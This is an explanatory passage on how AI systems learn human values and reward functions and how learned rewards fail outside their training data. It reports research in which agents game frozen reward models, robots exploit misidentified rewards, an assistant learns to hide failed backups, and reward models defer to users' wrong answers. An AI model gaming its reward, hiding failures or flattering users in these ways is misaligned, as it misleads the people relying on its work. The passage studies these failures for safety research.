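Another experiment used real people and the game Lunar Lander, in which the player steers a spacecraft on to a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the steering. Ten people played, and the researchers trained a network to imitate them. Human players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved as the researchers shifted its model of the player from near-perfect play towards human play. There was no sign that a small error in the model led to a terrible estimate.

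### Why the two results differ

The holiday example shows one reason both sets of theorems can be true. The learner put the penalty for the bill at 1,015 points when it was 1,005, an error of 1 per cent. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers in the reward function, so they would count this error as small. Skalse and Abate compare the rankings of plans, and the learned and true functions ranked going and not going in opposite orders. They criticise comparing the numbers because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders, as with the tea and coffee drinkers.

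Hong and colleagues didn't measure how well a plan based on the inferred reward would perform, because some new environments magnify even a small difference between the inferred and true rewards. They write that no one can put a limit on the loss in performance without knowing the new environment. Their optimistic result therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions after a distribution shift.

The two papers also differ in how many reward functions they allow. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one fits the data best, and in their experiments the learner had to find only one unknown number, so it couldn't infer pairs of enormous rewards that cancelled out. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that holds for every reward function in a much larger set. They agree that a smaller set could avoid some of their negative results, provided it still contained the true reward function. A designer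 who knows that only the position of a landing pad is in doubt can safely use such a set, but nobody knows how to draw one up for everything a person values.

### Means mistaken for ends

Some mistakes come from misidentifying why people prefer one result to another. The Bradley–Terry model assumes the reason is the rewards a result contains, but people also want things for what they expect to do with them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026) is about reward functions that confuse these two reasons.

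Suppose a family lives where there is a power cut in three months out of ten. Each month they can fill their generator's tank, which lowers their utility by 10 points. A power cut without fuel lowers it by 100 points, so a full tank is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 points and they buy the fuel. One learner infers that they dislike sitting in the dark, with a utility of −100. Another infers that they like having a full tank, with a utility of 30. Both learners predict the same purchases and, under the Boltzmann rule, the same rate of mistakes.

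The electricity company then repairs the grid, and the chance of a power cut falls to 1 per cent, so a full tank is worth only 1 point to the family. The first learner recalculates and stops buying fuel, while the second keeps paying 10 points a month because it still scores a full tank at 30. If the chance of a power cut instead rose to 90 per cent and the price of fuel rose to 50, the second learner would stop buying even though a full tank was worth 90.

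The second learner may know that the company has repaired the grid, but a fact about the old grid has become part of its utility function, where news about the grid can't change it. This is another reason learned utilities might extrapolate worse than learned physics. If the learner's world model relied on the old rate of power cuts, its predictions would soon fail and the learner would correct it.

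Even a slight confusion can cause trouble. Suppose a third learner correctly assigns −100 to sitting in the dark but also adds a bonus of 3 for every tank of fuel. After the repair, it scores the first tank at 4 and, like the first learner, doesn't buy at a price of 10. But if the price falls to 2, it will fill the garage with fuel, because it scores every extra tank at 3 even though the family has no use for it.

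### Evaluators who are wrong about what they judge

People who rate an AI's work can misunderstand what it did, as the owner did when carbon monoxide was filling the house. Lang and Forré (2025) study evaluators with such false beliefs and propose that a learner should model those beliefs. When an evaluator compares items, the learner would replace each item's score with the average utility of what the evaluator thinks may have happened.

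Suppose a woman compares two attempts by an assistant to back up her photographs. In the first, the backup succeeds but a warning appears, and she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it worked. In the second, the backup fails silently, and she is 95 per cent sure that it worked. She prefers the second attempt 90 per cent of the time. A standard reward model scores the silent failure 2.2 points higher, since σ(2.2) is about 0.9, and an assistant trained on that score learns to hide its failures.

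A learner that knows her beliefs instead attributes her preference to a difference of 0.95u − 0.50u = 0.45u, where u is the value of a successful backup. Setting this equal to 2.2 gives u ≈ 4.9, so the learner correctly concludes that she values backups and would have preferred the first attempt had she known the facts.

The correction depends on the learner being right about what she believes. If it swapped the two percentages, and so assumed that the warning had reassured her and the blank screen had worried her, it would calculate u ≈ −4.9 and conclude that she dislikes having backups. Her beliefs are part of what Mindermann and Armstrong call the planner, so a wrong assumption about them can reverse the inferred values. They are easier to check than most of the planner, because the learner can ask her whether she thinks the backup worked. Checking them becomes harder when an AI's work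 is so complicated that the evaluator has no clear idea of what it did.

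## What happens when new states no longer fit the concepts people value?

In the examples so far, the learner and the person have described the world in the same terms. The robot's model of the room included a rug, and only its score was uncertain. But people also value friendship, privacy and consent, which don't appear in a physical description of the world. An *ontology* is the set of concepts that a model or a statement of values uses to describe the world. When a learner replaces its world model with a better one, its utility function may still refer to concepts that the new model doesn't contain.

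An improvement in the learner's model of physics can leave the old utility function without inputs, even if nothing in the owner's house changes.

### Translating a goal into a new world model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses the term *ontological crisis* for what happens when an agent's new model of the world lacks the concepts that define its goal. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the programmers can define the goal in terms of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, which may not refer to atoms at all, and can no longer work out how good a state is.

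The programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal by sensor readings, which exist whatever theory the agent holds. De Blanc rejects this because a reading is only a proxy for what people care about. An agent whose goal was a thermometer reading of 21 °C could warm the thermometer instead of the room.

He proposes translating the utility function instead. Let U₀ be the utility function for the old model's states. For each state t of the new model, a map φ gives the probability φ(s | t) that t corresponds to the old state s. The new utility is then an average of old ones:

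U₁(t) = Σ φ(s | t) · U₀(s)

To find φ, de Blanc adds a second map in the opposite direction and adjusts both until each model can simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the prediction back, it should end up close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree on what the agent will see. De Blanc measures the mismatches by Kullback–Leibler divergence and uses a simple search program that makes their total as small as it can.

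He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand. The agent can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five places. The best of ten searches matched the new ends to the old ends, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle place almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

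The answer would be less obvious if the programmers had wanted the agent at the third place from the left. De Blanc's φ would then give the fourth place in the new corridor a utility of 1 and the middle about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is right if the programmers wanted it one step from the right end, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left end. These were the same place in the old corridor, so the programmers had no reason to say which they meant.

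The method also can't distinguish between old states that play the same part in every prediction, since swapping them leaves the total mismatch unchanged. For an agent that only watches faces, sincere and faked happiness might be two such states. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. He offered it mainly to get others to work on the problem.

### Concepts in a person's head

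De Blanc's programmers write the first ontology themselves, so they know what its concepts are. A value learner doesn't have this advantage, because the concepts that matter are in a person's head. *The Pointers Problem*, a forum essay by John Wentworth, explains why this is difficult even if the person is a perfectly rational maximiser of expected utility.

People's values mostly concern things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. In Wentworth's terms, utility is a function of latent variables in the person's own world model. Steinhardt's worry was that the utility function is itself a latent variable in the AI's model, and that the designers might get that model wrong. Wentworth considers his problem more severe because designers can't choose the person's model.

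One of his examples is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI could do to help. If it plans with the person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions, since that model contains ghosts. If it plans with its own model, the person's utility function has no input.

Asking people to judge the results doesn't remove the difficulty. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. In some, a genocide is happening in a distant country, but most of the pictures don't show it. People rank a world low only when they happen to see mass graves on the news, so the AI may learn that they prefer genocides to go unreported. It could instead ask people to rank its possible actions, but they can't foresee all the consequences,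 and some actions won't fit their concepts. Someone living before modern science would have had no way to think about genetic engineering.

Many concepts refer to something that other minds could find. Trees occur all over the Earth, and examining one tells you something about the others, so an alien or an AI with a very different world model would probably find the concept useful too. Wentworth considers it an open problem to say in general when a person's concept corresponds to something in the world, and what it corresponds to.

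This is a reason for utilities to extrapolate worse than physics even when data is plentiful. A world model can replace a concept with one that predicts better, without working out how the two relate. A utility function must still represent what the person cared about, so every improvement in P can require a revision of U.

### What survived the loss of the ether

Stuart Armstrong thinks problems of this kind are central to AI alignment. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he defines *model splintering* as what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down, and *concept extrapolation* as extending those concepts to the new situation. He sees a continuum from easy cases, such as whether a car painted a new colour is still a car, to hard ones, such as a change of ontology.

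Armstrong's first example of splintering is the ether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. When physicists abandoned it, most of the physics built on it survived. He suggested Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism as something that had broken, but the host, Daniel Filan, objected that they were already consistent with relativity. Armstrong then turned to mass and energy, which did have to change.

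Newton's physics gives a moving body an energy of mv²/2, where m is its mass and v its speed. Relativity gives (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). For an airliner, the two formulas differ by less than one part in a trillion. At a tenth of the speed of light the old formula is 0.75 per cent too low, and at nine-tenths it is 69 per cent too low. Physicists could decide which quantity to call "energy" by experiment rather than preference, because only the relativistic total stayed the same when fast particles collided.

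Armstrong warns that physics may be misleading here, because its concepts usually have one clear successor. He thinks this is because the underlying laws are simple and the older concepts approximated them. He adds that physicists may have discarded other possible successors. Even so, temperature has two successors, a physical quantity defined in terms of energy and entropy, and how hot or cold something feels. On a frosty morning, a metal railing and a wooden bench can be at the same physical temperature, but the railing feels colder because it draws heat out of the hand faster. An assistant told to keep a house "warm enough" should use the physical quantity to stop the pipes freezing and the feeling to keep the owner comfortable.

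The parts of consent could separate in the same way. When someone agrees to an operation, they usually say yes, understand what they are agreeing to, and would have agreed if the doctor had put it a little differently. Suppose an AI is persuasive enough to get a yes from almost anyone. Its patients understand the operation and nobody threatens them, but most of them would have refused after a different conversation. Whether they have consented depends on which part of the old concept matters most, and we can't settle that with an experiment like the one with colliding particles.

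Some moral concepts seem to have been extended well. Armstrong's favourite case is the statement that "all men are created equal". Its writers did not intend it as an argument for votes for women, but he thinks it leads there fairly directly. He also thinks human rights have been easy to extend because the boundary between humans and other animals is clear. Where it is unclear who counts as human, as with embryos, people disagree bitterly. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, the concept of human rights would be harder to apply.

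We should be careful about counting votes for women as a success in the same sense as relativistic energy, because the people judging the change inherited the values it helped shape. Armstrong acknowledges that what counts as extrapolating "well" is itself a judgement based on our values. He also thinks that if history had started again from the same human urges towards fairness, it might have arrived at a different concept of equality. In slides for a talk, he lists successive theories of physics, from Aristotle's to quantum mechanics, and moralities based on honour, shame, guilt, law, religion and utility. Physicists can explain why Newton's theory worked as well as it did, and hardly anybody still uses Aristotle's, but all the listed moralities still have followers.

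### Learning several versions of a concept at once

A learner can at least find out that a concept has more than one possible successor. Some hospital X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain used to treat it. A network trained on these images may learn to detect the drain and then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this as an example of data that fit several rules equally well. Training several networks separately won't necessarily reveal the other rules, because the networks all tend to pick the simplest one.

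Their method, DivDis, is designed to find the other rules. Suppose the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. DivDis trains one network with two outputs, called heads, and each head must label these pictures correctly. The network also receives unlabelled pictures from the new setting, including cows on sand and camels on grass. Training pushes the heads towards statistically independent predictions on these unlabelled pictures, so that knowing one head's answer gives no information about the other's. One head can then learn to recognise animals and the other backgrounds.

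Rewarding the heads only for disagreeing would not work as well, because a head could rely on the same feature as the first and give the opposite answer on every new picture. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, a head that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background disagree on only half the pictures, but their answers are independent.

Then DivDis picks out the pictures on which the heads disagree most, obtains their correct labels, and keeps the head that does best on them. In the example, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would be enough. In tests where a misleading feature matched the labels perfectly throughout the training data, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting outperformed two methods that retrained a network with 128 such labels. On Waterbirds, a standard test that pairs birds with misleading backgrounds, it improved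 accuracy by over 15 per cent on the group of pictures classified least accurately.

Aligned AI, the company Armstrong founded with Rebecca Gorman, applied a similar idea to rewards. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the left and has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, but in testing the coin could be anywhere.

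Their algorithm, ACE, first explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. It compared what it had seen there with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two. In another version, a person looked at a picture that scored highly under each candidate and chose the one with the coin. The agent then trained briefly on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

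| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among three rightward moves | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose between them | 71.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than fourfold improvement, because 71.7 is 16.2 points above the random agent's score and 59.1 is only 3.6 points above it. The best agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of the levels. Some of its advantage may come from practising in the new levels, which the standard agent did not do. But the researchers show it turning back for a coin in a level where the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, which is good evidence that it had a different goal.

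They hoped that ACE would solve many similar problems and eventually choose between candidates without help. Fortune (2023) reported that Aligned AI had raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million and was waiting for a patent on ACE. *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, company publicity in Silicon Canals, lists products for detecting attempts to trick chatbots and for reducing gender bias in text. The CoinRun paper tests ACE in one game and doesn't publish the algorithm, so it gives other researchers little to build on.

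### Which candidates does the learner consider?

Asking a person to choose between candidates is only a stopgap, Armstrong told AXRP. He thinks getting the right candidate on the list solves most of the problem. In one of his examples, each image shows a zero above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a learner could classify the images equally well by the upper left curve of one zero, or by hundreds of other details. Unlabelled data narrows the list. The learner has to separate top from bottom if the new images put a zero above a one, and left from right if they join the left half of one digit to the right half of another.

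So these methods need examples of the new situation, though not labels for them. DivDis can't discover that "cow" might mean "animal on grass" unless somebody supplies a picture of a cow that isn't on grass. For states that nobody has reached, a world model would have to simulate the examples. Better physics would then help the learner extrapolate utilities, if the simulation included the features people care about. A model that correctly predicted the persuaded patients' answers, but not what they would have said in a different conversation, wouldn't show that consent had splintered.

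The list also has to exclude absurd candidates. Filan pointed out that Bitcoin's blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a new maximum length almost every day. Suppose a man has always wanted more money. Everything he has done also fits the hypothesis that he wants more money until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and less after that. All the evidence for gravity likewise fits a theory in which it reverses next Tuesday, but scientists ignore that theory because it is needlessly complicated.

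Armstrong would also use simplicity, but he doesn't want to rely on it much. He would add evidence from *meta-preferences*, which are people's preferences about what their preferences should be. If asked whether he wanted his wishes to reverse when the blockchain got longer, the man would say no. Armstrong acknowledges that using this answer as evidence requires a normative assumption about what people's statements reveal. Filan kept asking how a programmer would write this into an AI, and Armstrong could offer only a rough outline, in which the AI would look for the extension that best satisfied several criteria at once.

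### Moral theories at the extremes

Strong arms and a strong grip usually go together, but the person with the strongest arms is rarely the one with the strongest grip. *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (Alexander, 2018) applies this to happiness. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask whether life is meaningful. Everybody still agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain. Children learn the word "happy" from cases like these, which don't settle whether it means rating your life highly, feeling positive emotions or finding life meaningful.

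Alexander thinks morality works in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. He compares them to lines on BART, the railway whose passengers McFadden tried to forecast. Several lines share the track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger on that stretch can take any of them. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the network. An AI that could rebuild the world would face choices far outside the range where these moralities agree. A utilitarian might then want to turn all matter into euphoric nervous tissue, which a religious believer would find abominable.

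Alexander doubts that the strength example captures this, since people with an exceptional grip at least have good arms. The strength figures describe ordinary bodies, in which exercise and size affect both measurements, but a powerful AI could produce pleasure directly, without the friends, work and health that normally come with it. The correlation observed in ordinary life would then be of little use for predicting the result.

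The divergence is also a problem within a single person. Alexander says he feels intuitively that he should follow all the lines at once, so he is uneasy about any outcome that follows one perfectly but goes the opposite way from another. A learner that modelled him perfectly would find the same conflict. He notes that this is a problem only for people who, like him, think morality depends on what people have in mind when they use moral words. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of human opinion could say that one line leads to the right place, though an AI would still have to find out which.

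### Is there a correct utility to find?

A ball that falls for 10 seconds travels a definite distance even if nobody measures it, but a person's utility for a state nobody has imagined may not be definite in the same way. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has argued that human values probably suffer from distribution shift just as machine learning does. In a strange enough situation, they might stop applying or produce more or less random judgments. A learner that copied a person perfectly would then copy the randomness too.

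Psychologists have found something similar with ordinary bets. In experiments published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people choose a likely small win, such as a 90 per cent chance of $10, over an unlikely large one, such as a 10 per cent chance of $90, but put a higher price on the second bet. A learner trained on these people's choices would give the first bet a higher utility, but one trained on their prices would rank the bets the other way, and no utility function can produce both rankings. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, by a process that depends on the question.

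Some preferences, such as not wanting to be set on fire, don't have to be constructed. But if the wording of a question can reverse how people rank two simple bets, it will probably matter at least as much for outcomes they have never thought about.

A utility function may therefore be the wrong description of what the brain contains. The brain may instead represent value through affect, the good or bad feeling that comes with an experience or thought. If so, a person's value for a new outcome is roughly the feeling it produces. A learner might predict that feeling very well and still find that two accurate descriptions of the same outcome produce opposite feelings.

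The usual reply is that people can revise their first reactions. Someone who sees that their choice and their prices conflict can reconsider and decide which to keep. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests that people can extend their values to new cases using meta-preferences they already have, such as consistency, simplicity, respect for the individual and analogy with other values. On this view, the correct utility is the one a person would reach by reflecting in ways they approve of, even if they have no opinion now.

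Different reasonable ways of reflecting on a new state may lead to different answers. The owner might welcome the drug that makes every temperature feel pleasant if they compare it with a painkiller, but refuse it if they compare it with losing the ability to feel burns. Both analogies are reasonable, and consistency doesn't favour either. If most reasonable ways of reflecting eventually lead to the same answer, the learner has a definite target, however hard it is to learn. Otherwise, no amount of data could make one answer correct, and the learner's regret in that state has no definite value, because regret measures how much true value a policy loses.

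Armstrong thinks human value has no true essence to discover, but he doesn't conclude that alignment must fail. He would settle for any extension from a family that people would find adequate and survivable. *Reward splintering for AI design* likewise proposes that when meta-preferences leave several extensions open, the AI should take a conservative mix of them and accept that there is nothing more to learn.

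One way to mix values conservatively is to give each candidate value diminishing returns. Suppose one candidate measure of a good life counts pleasant hours, another counts meaningful hours, and the AI must divide 100 hours between them. If it adds the two totals but gives pleasant hours 1 per cent more weight, it should spend all 100 on pleasure. If it maximises log x + log(100 − x) instead, where x is the number of pleasant hours, it should spend 50 on each, and giving pleasant hours 1 per cent more weight would add only about a quarter of an hour of pleasure. Armstrong makes the same point about the *Mona Lisa*. Most people have no idea how many human lives it is worth, but very few of the answers they might give would lead to a world without art or a world without people.

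Armstrong concedes that the mix fails when the candidates have opposite goals. Alexander gives a similar example, in which utilitarianism could split if creating and destroying people became easy. One version would call for as many happy people as possible, while another would call for nobody to be born. If each new life is a gain under the first version and an equal loss under the second, the average is zero, and the AI has no reason to prefer a full planet to an empty one.

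## How do learned reward functions fail outside their training data?

A learned reward function can fail in new states even when there is no doubt about the correct reward. In most experiments on this question, the researchers wrote the true reward function themselves and generated the training labels from it. The learner therefore didn't have to interpret irrational people or extend disputed concepts, and the researchers could measure exactly how much true reward the resulting behaviour lost.

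### Freezing the reward model

The best-known result comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents to play nine video games without seeing the score. A reward model supplied the agents' rewards, and it learned from comparisons between clips of play lasting about 1.7 seconds. In most runs, a program made these comparisons by choosing the clip with the higher true reward. The agent and the reward model trained at the same time, so the program kept labelling new clips of the agent's current behaviour.

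The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This should have been easier, since the reward model was already trained. But the new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. There, the model's predicted reward rose during training while the true score collapsed. Leike and colleagues reprinted a graph of one of these failures as their example of an agent gaming a reward model.

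Such loopholes did not last while the reward model was still being trained. Once an agent exploited one often enough, clips of the exploit appeared among the pairs to be compared, and training on the new labels lowered the reward for it. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model.

A reward model that served one agent well can mislead the next because the first agent determined what was in the data. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, showed this with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outer room. Some of the reward models gave a spot in the outer room a higher score than anywhere inside, and a number of new agents trained on them earned almost nothing. (Averaging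 five reward models prevented this, because it flattened the false peaks.)

McKinney and colleagues also trained a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, varying how long it practised between rounds of labelling but keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With more practice, the first agent ran better, but new agents trained on the frozen reward model ran worse. With the longest practice periods, the clips showed almost nothing but good running. The researchers suspect that the reward model was trained on too few examples of bad running to guide an untrained agent. They found no significant effect of this kind in the two rooms, so the effect may depend on the task.

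### Right scores for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also score all its training data correctly by following the wrong rule. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used a grid where an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. They trained a network on the true rewards, which is easier than learning from comparisons, and then tested it on handmade pictures. The network gave about 1 point to a picture with no goal, and about 0 to a picture with two goals where the agent had reached one. It had apparently learned to give a point whenever no goal was visible. This rule was always right in training because the agent hides the goal when standing on it.

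In a grid with two goals, where a goal is always visible, this network's scores were wrong, but agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network gave about 0 to reaching a goal and slightly less to everything else, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. Michaud and colleagues had to imagine an object that deletes every goal when the agent touches it to produce a disastrous failure. An agent maximising the learned reward would head for that object and never earn a real point.

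In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) report experiments in which the behaviour failed too. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, with labels that came from the true reward. Then they trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true one:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
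|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to score how far in front of the mouth the spoon was, with less being better, when it should have scored the distance in either direction. In a simplified version, let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values past the mouth. The true score is −|x| and the learned score is −x. The two are equal whenever the spoon is in front of the mouth, so nearly all the recorded attempts fit both. At 10 centimetres past the mouth, however, the true score is −10 and the learned score is +10. A policy that maximises the learned score therefore moves the spoon towards the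 back of the patient's head.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. In the test data, the reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it scored folding and spinning together above both. Joint speed did not directly affect the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed such irrelevant measurements from the reward model's input, the robot's performance improved drastically, and the more of these measurements they left in, the worse it did.

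They also found that accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted how well the trained policies would behave. Some reward models with over 99 per cent accuracy produced bad policies, and in some cases a more accurate model produced a worse policy. The held-out comparisons came from the same kinds of attempts as the training data, but the trained policies did things that were not in those attempts.

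### How a small average error becomes a large loss

Suppose a reward model scores every state correctly except one, which makes up 0.0001 of the data. The model gives this state a value of 10 when its true value is −90, so the model's average error is only 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01. A test on 1,000 states drawn at random from the same data would miss this state more than 90 per cent of the time.

If a planner uses the model to choose where to go, and the best other state is worth 8, the planner will pick the faulty state because the model values it at 10. A policy that always goes there incurs the full error of 100 on every visit. Its regret is 98 points per visit, because it gets −90 instead of 8.

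If the model had erred in the other direction and scored the state at −190, the error would have done no harm, because the planner would have avoided the state anyway. A search for high scores skips errors like this and finds the ones that make a bad state look good. Overrated states also tend to be rare in the data, because the learner would have corrected a large error in a state it saw often.

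A wider search makes the planner more likely to find an option that the learned reward function badly overrates. If one option in 10,000 is badly overrated, a planner has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one among 10 options, but is almost certain to find one among 100,000. Optimisation can therefore cause distribution shift even when the world has not changed since training, because it leads the planner into states that the training data hardly covered.

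Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove general results of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. One result is that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data give every combination of state and action a positive probability. But how low the error must be depends on the rarest combination, because an average error of ε allows an error of up to ε/p in a state with probability p. In the example, where p is 0.0001, the average error would have to be below 0.0001 to rule out an error of more than 1 point in the rare state.

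The other main result, by contrast, is that for any average error a developer will accept, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can achieve it and still lead to high regret. This can happen when a bad policy visits only states that are rare enough in the data. Collecting data more cleverly may not help if there are many bad policies. If more than 100 of them visit entirely separate states, the states visited by at least one must make up less than 1 per cent of the data. Fluri and colleagues also show that similar problems persist when developers penalise a policy for moving away from a trusted starting policy, as they usually do in RLHF.

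Like the theorem about changed odds, this result shows that a bad reward model can fit the data, but not that training will produce one. The robots that Tien and colleagues trained are evidence that ordinary training sometimes does. Tien and colleagues measured accuracy on comparisons rather than average error in the reward, but they also found good results on the data and large losses after optimisation.

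### How far can optimisation go before it hurts?

*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced the human with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They used the gold model to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. Then they optimised answers to score highly on a proxy and checked how they scored on the gold model.

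The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the original ones by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. They found that the gold score followed this curve:

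R(d) = d(α − βd)

The score starts at 0, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to 0 at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives these results:

| Number of answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
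| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Choosing the best of 60,000 answers is then worse than choosing the best of 10. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted results well up to n = 60,000. When they trained the language model on the proxy's scores with reinforcement learning, the gold score again rose and then fell, but a slightly different curve fitted, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

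Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in quality to the proxy failing on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy may reward extra length far beyond the point where it helps. Noise in the proxy can't easily explain the decline. Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for positive errors, so each extra point on the proxy brings only half a point of quality on average. That is still a gain, so more optimisation would never make the answers worse.

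Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the decline in the gold score. Surprisingly, a larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, though the researchers compared only two sizes. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model.

Stopping to collect new labels should help much more. Suppose α and β stay the same in each round and the distances add up. Then splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a freshly trained proxy, raises the final score by βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5 in the reinforcement learning curve, one round of d = 7.4 produces no gain, while four rounds of a quarter that distance produce a total gain of about 5.1. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions and expect the formula to break down when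 the rounds get very short. The predicted benefit is at least consistent with the Atari result that agents exploited frozen reward models but not updated ones.

The gold model stands in for people, but it is a network of the same family as the proxies, so they may share mistakes that a person would notice. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they really want. Finally, the systems were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought later systems might learn to do this, in which case the curves might no longer hold.

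The problem also occurs in *direct alignment algorithms*, which train a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms. The paper used the judgements of GPT-4, a language model, as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for a preference for long answers didn't stop the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

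### Reward models in 2026

Developers have known about most of these problems for years, and their reward models are now much better. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the known flaws remain. They examined five publicly available reward models for language, four at or near the top of a standard leaderboard and an older one, DeBERTa. They changed details of a question or an answer that should not affect which answer is better, and checked whether the ranking changed.

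One test used school mathematics problems, each with a short correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded from about 170 words to nearly 480. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually picked the correct one when it was padded, because it scored long answers higher. Several of the newer models had the opposite flaw and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

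All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average, and when both answers were wrong, the models scored the confident one higher. The position of an answer in a list of options also affected the results.

The clearest failures appeared when the user suggested an answer. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right without any suggestion, then added a wrong answer from the user. The models favoured that answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The worst of the newer models, which favoured it in 58 per cent of cases, also agreed with the user almost every time the user was right, so it seems to have been deferring to the user more than judging the answer.

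Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to length by taking the difference between the average activity for padded answers and the average for short ones. They then removed that direction before the model calculated its score. This weakened the length bias and only slightly lowered average accuracy on a broad test, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The same method failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong answers had side effects, such as reducing agreement with right ones.

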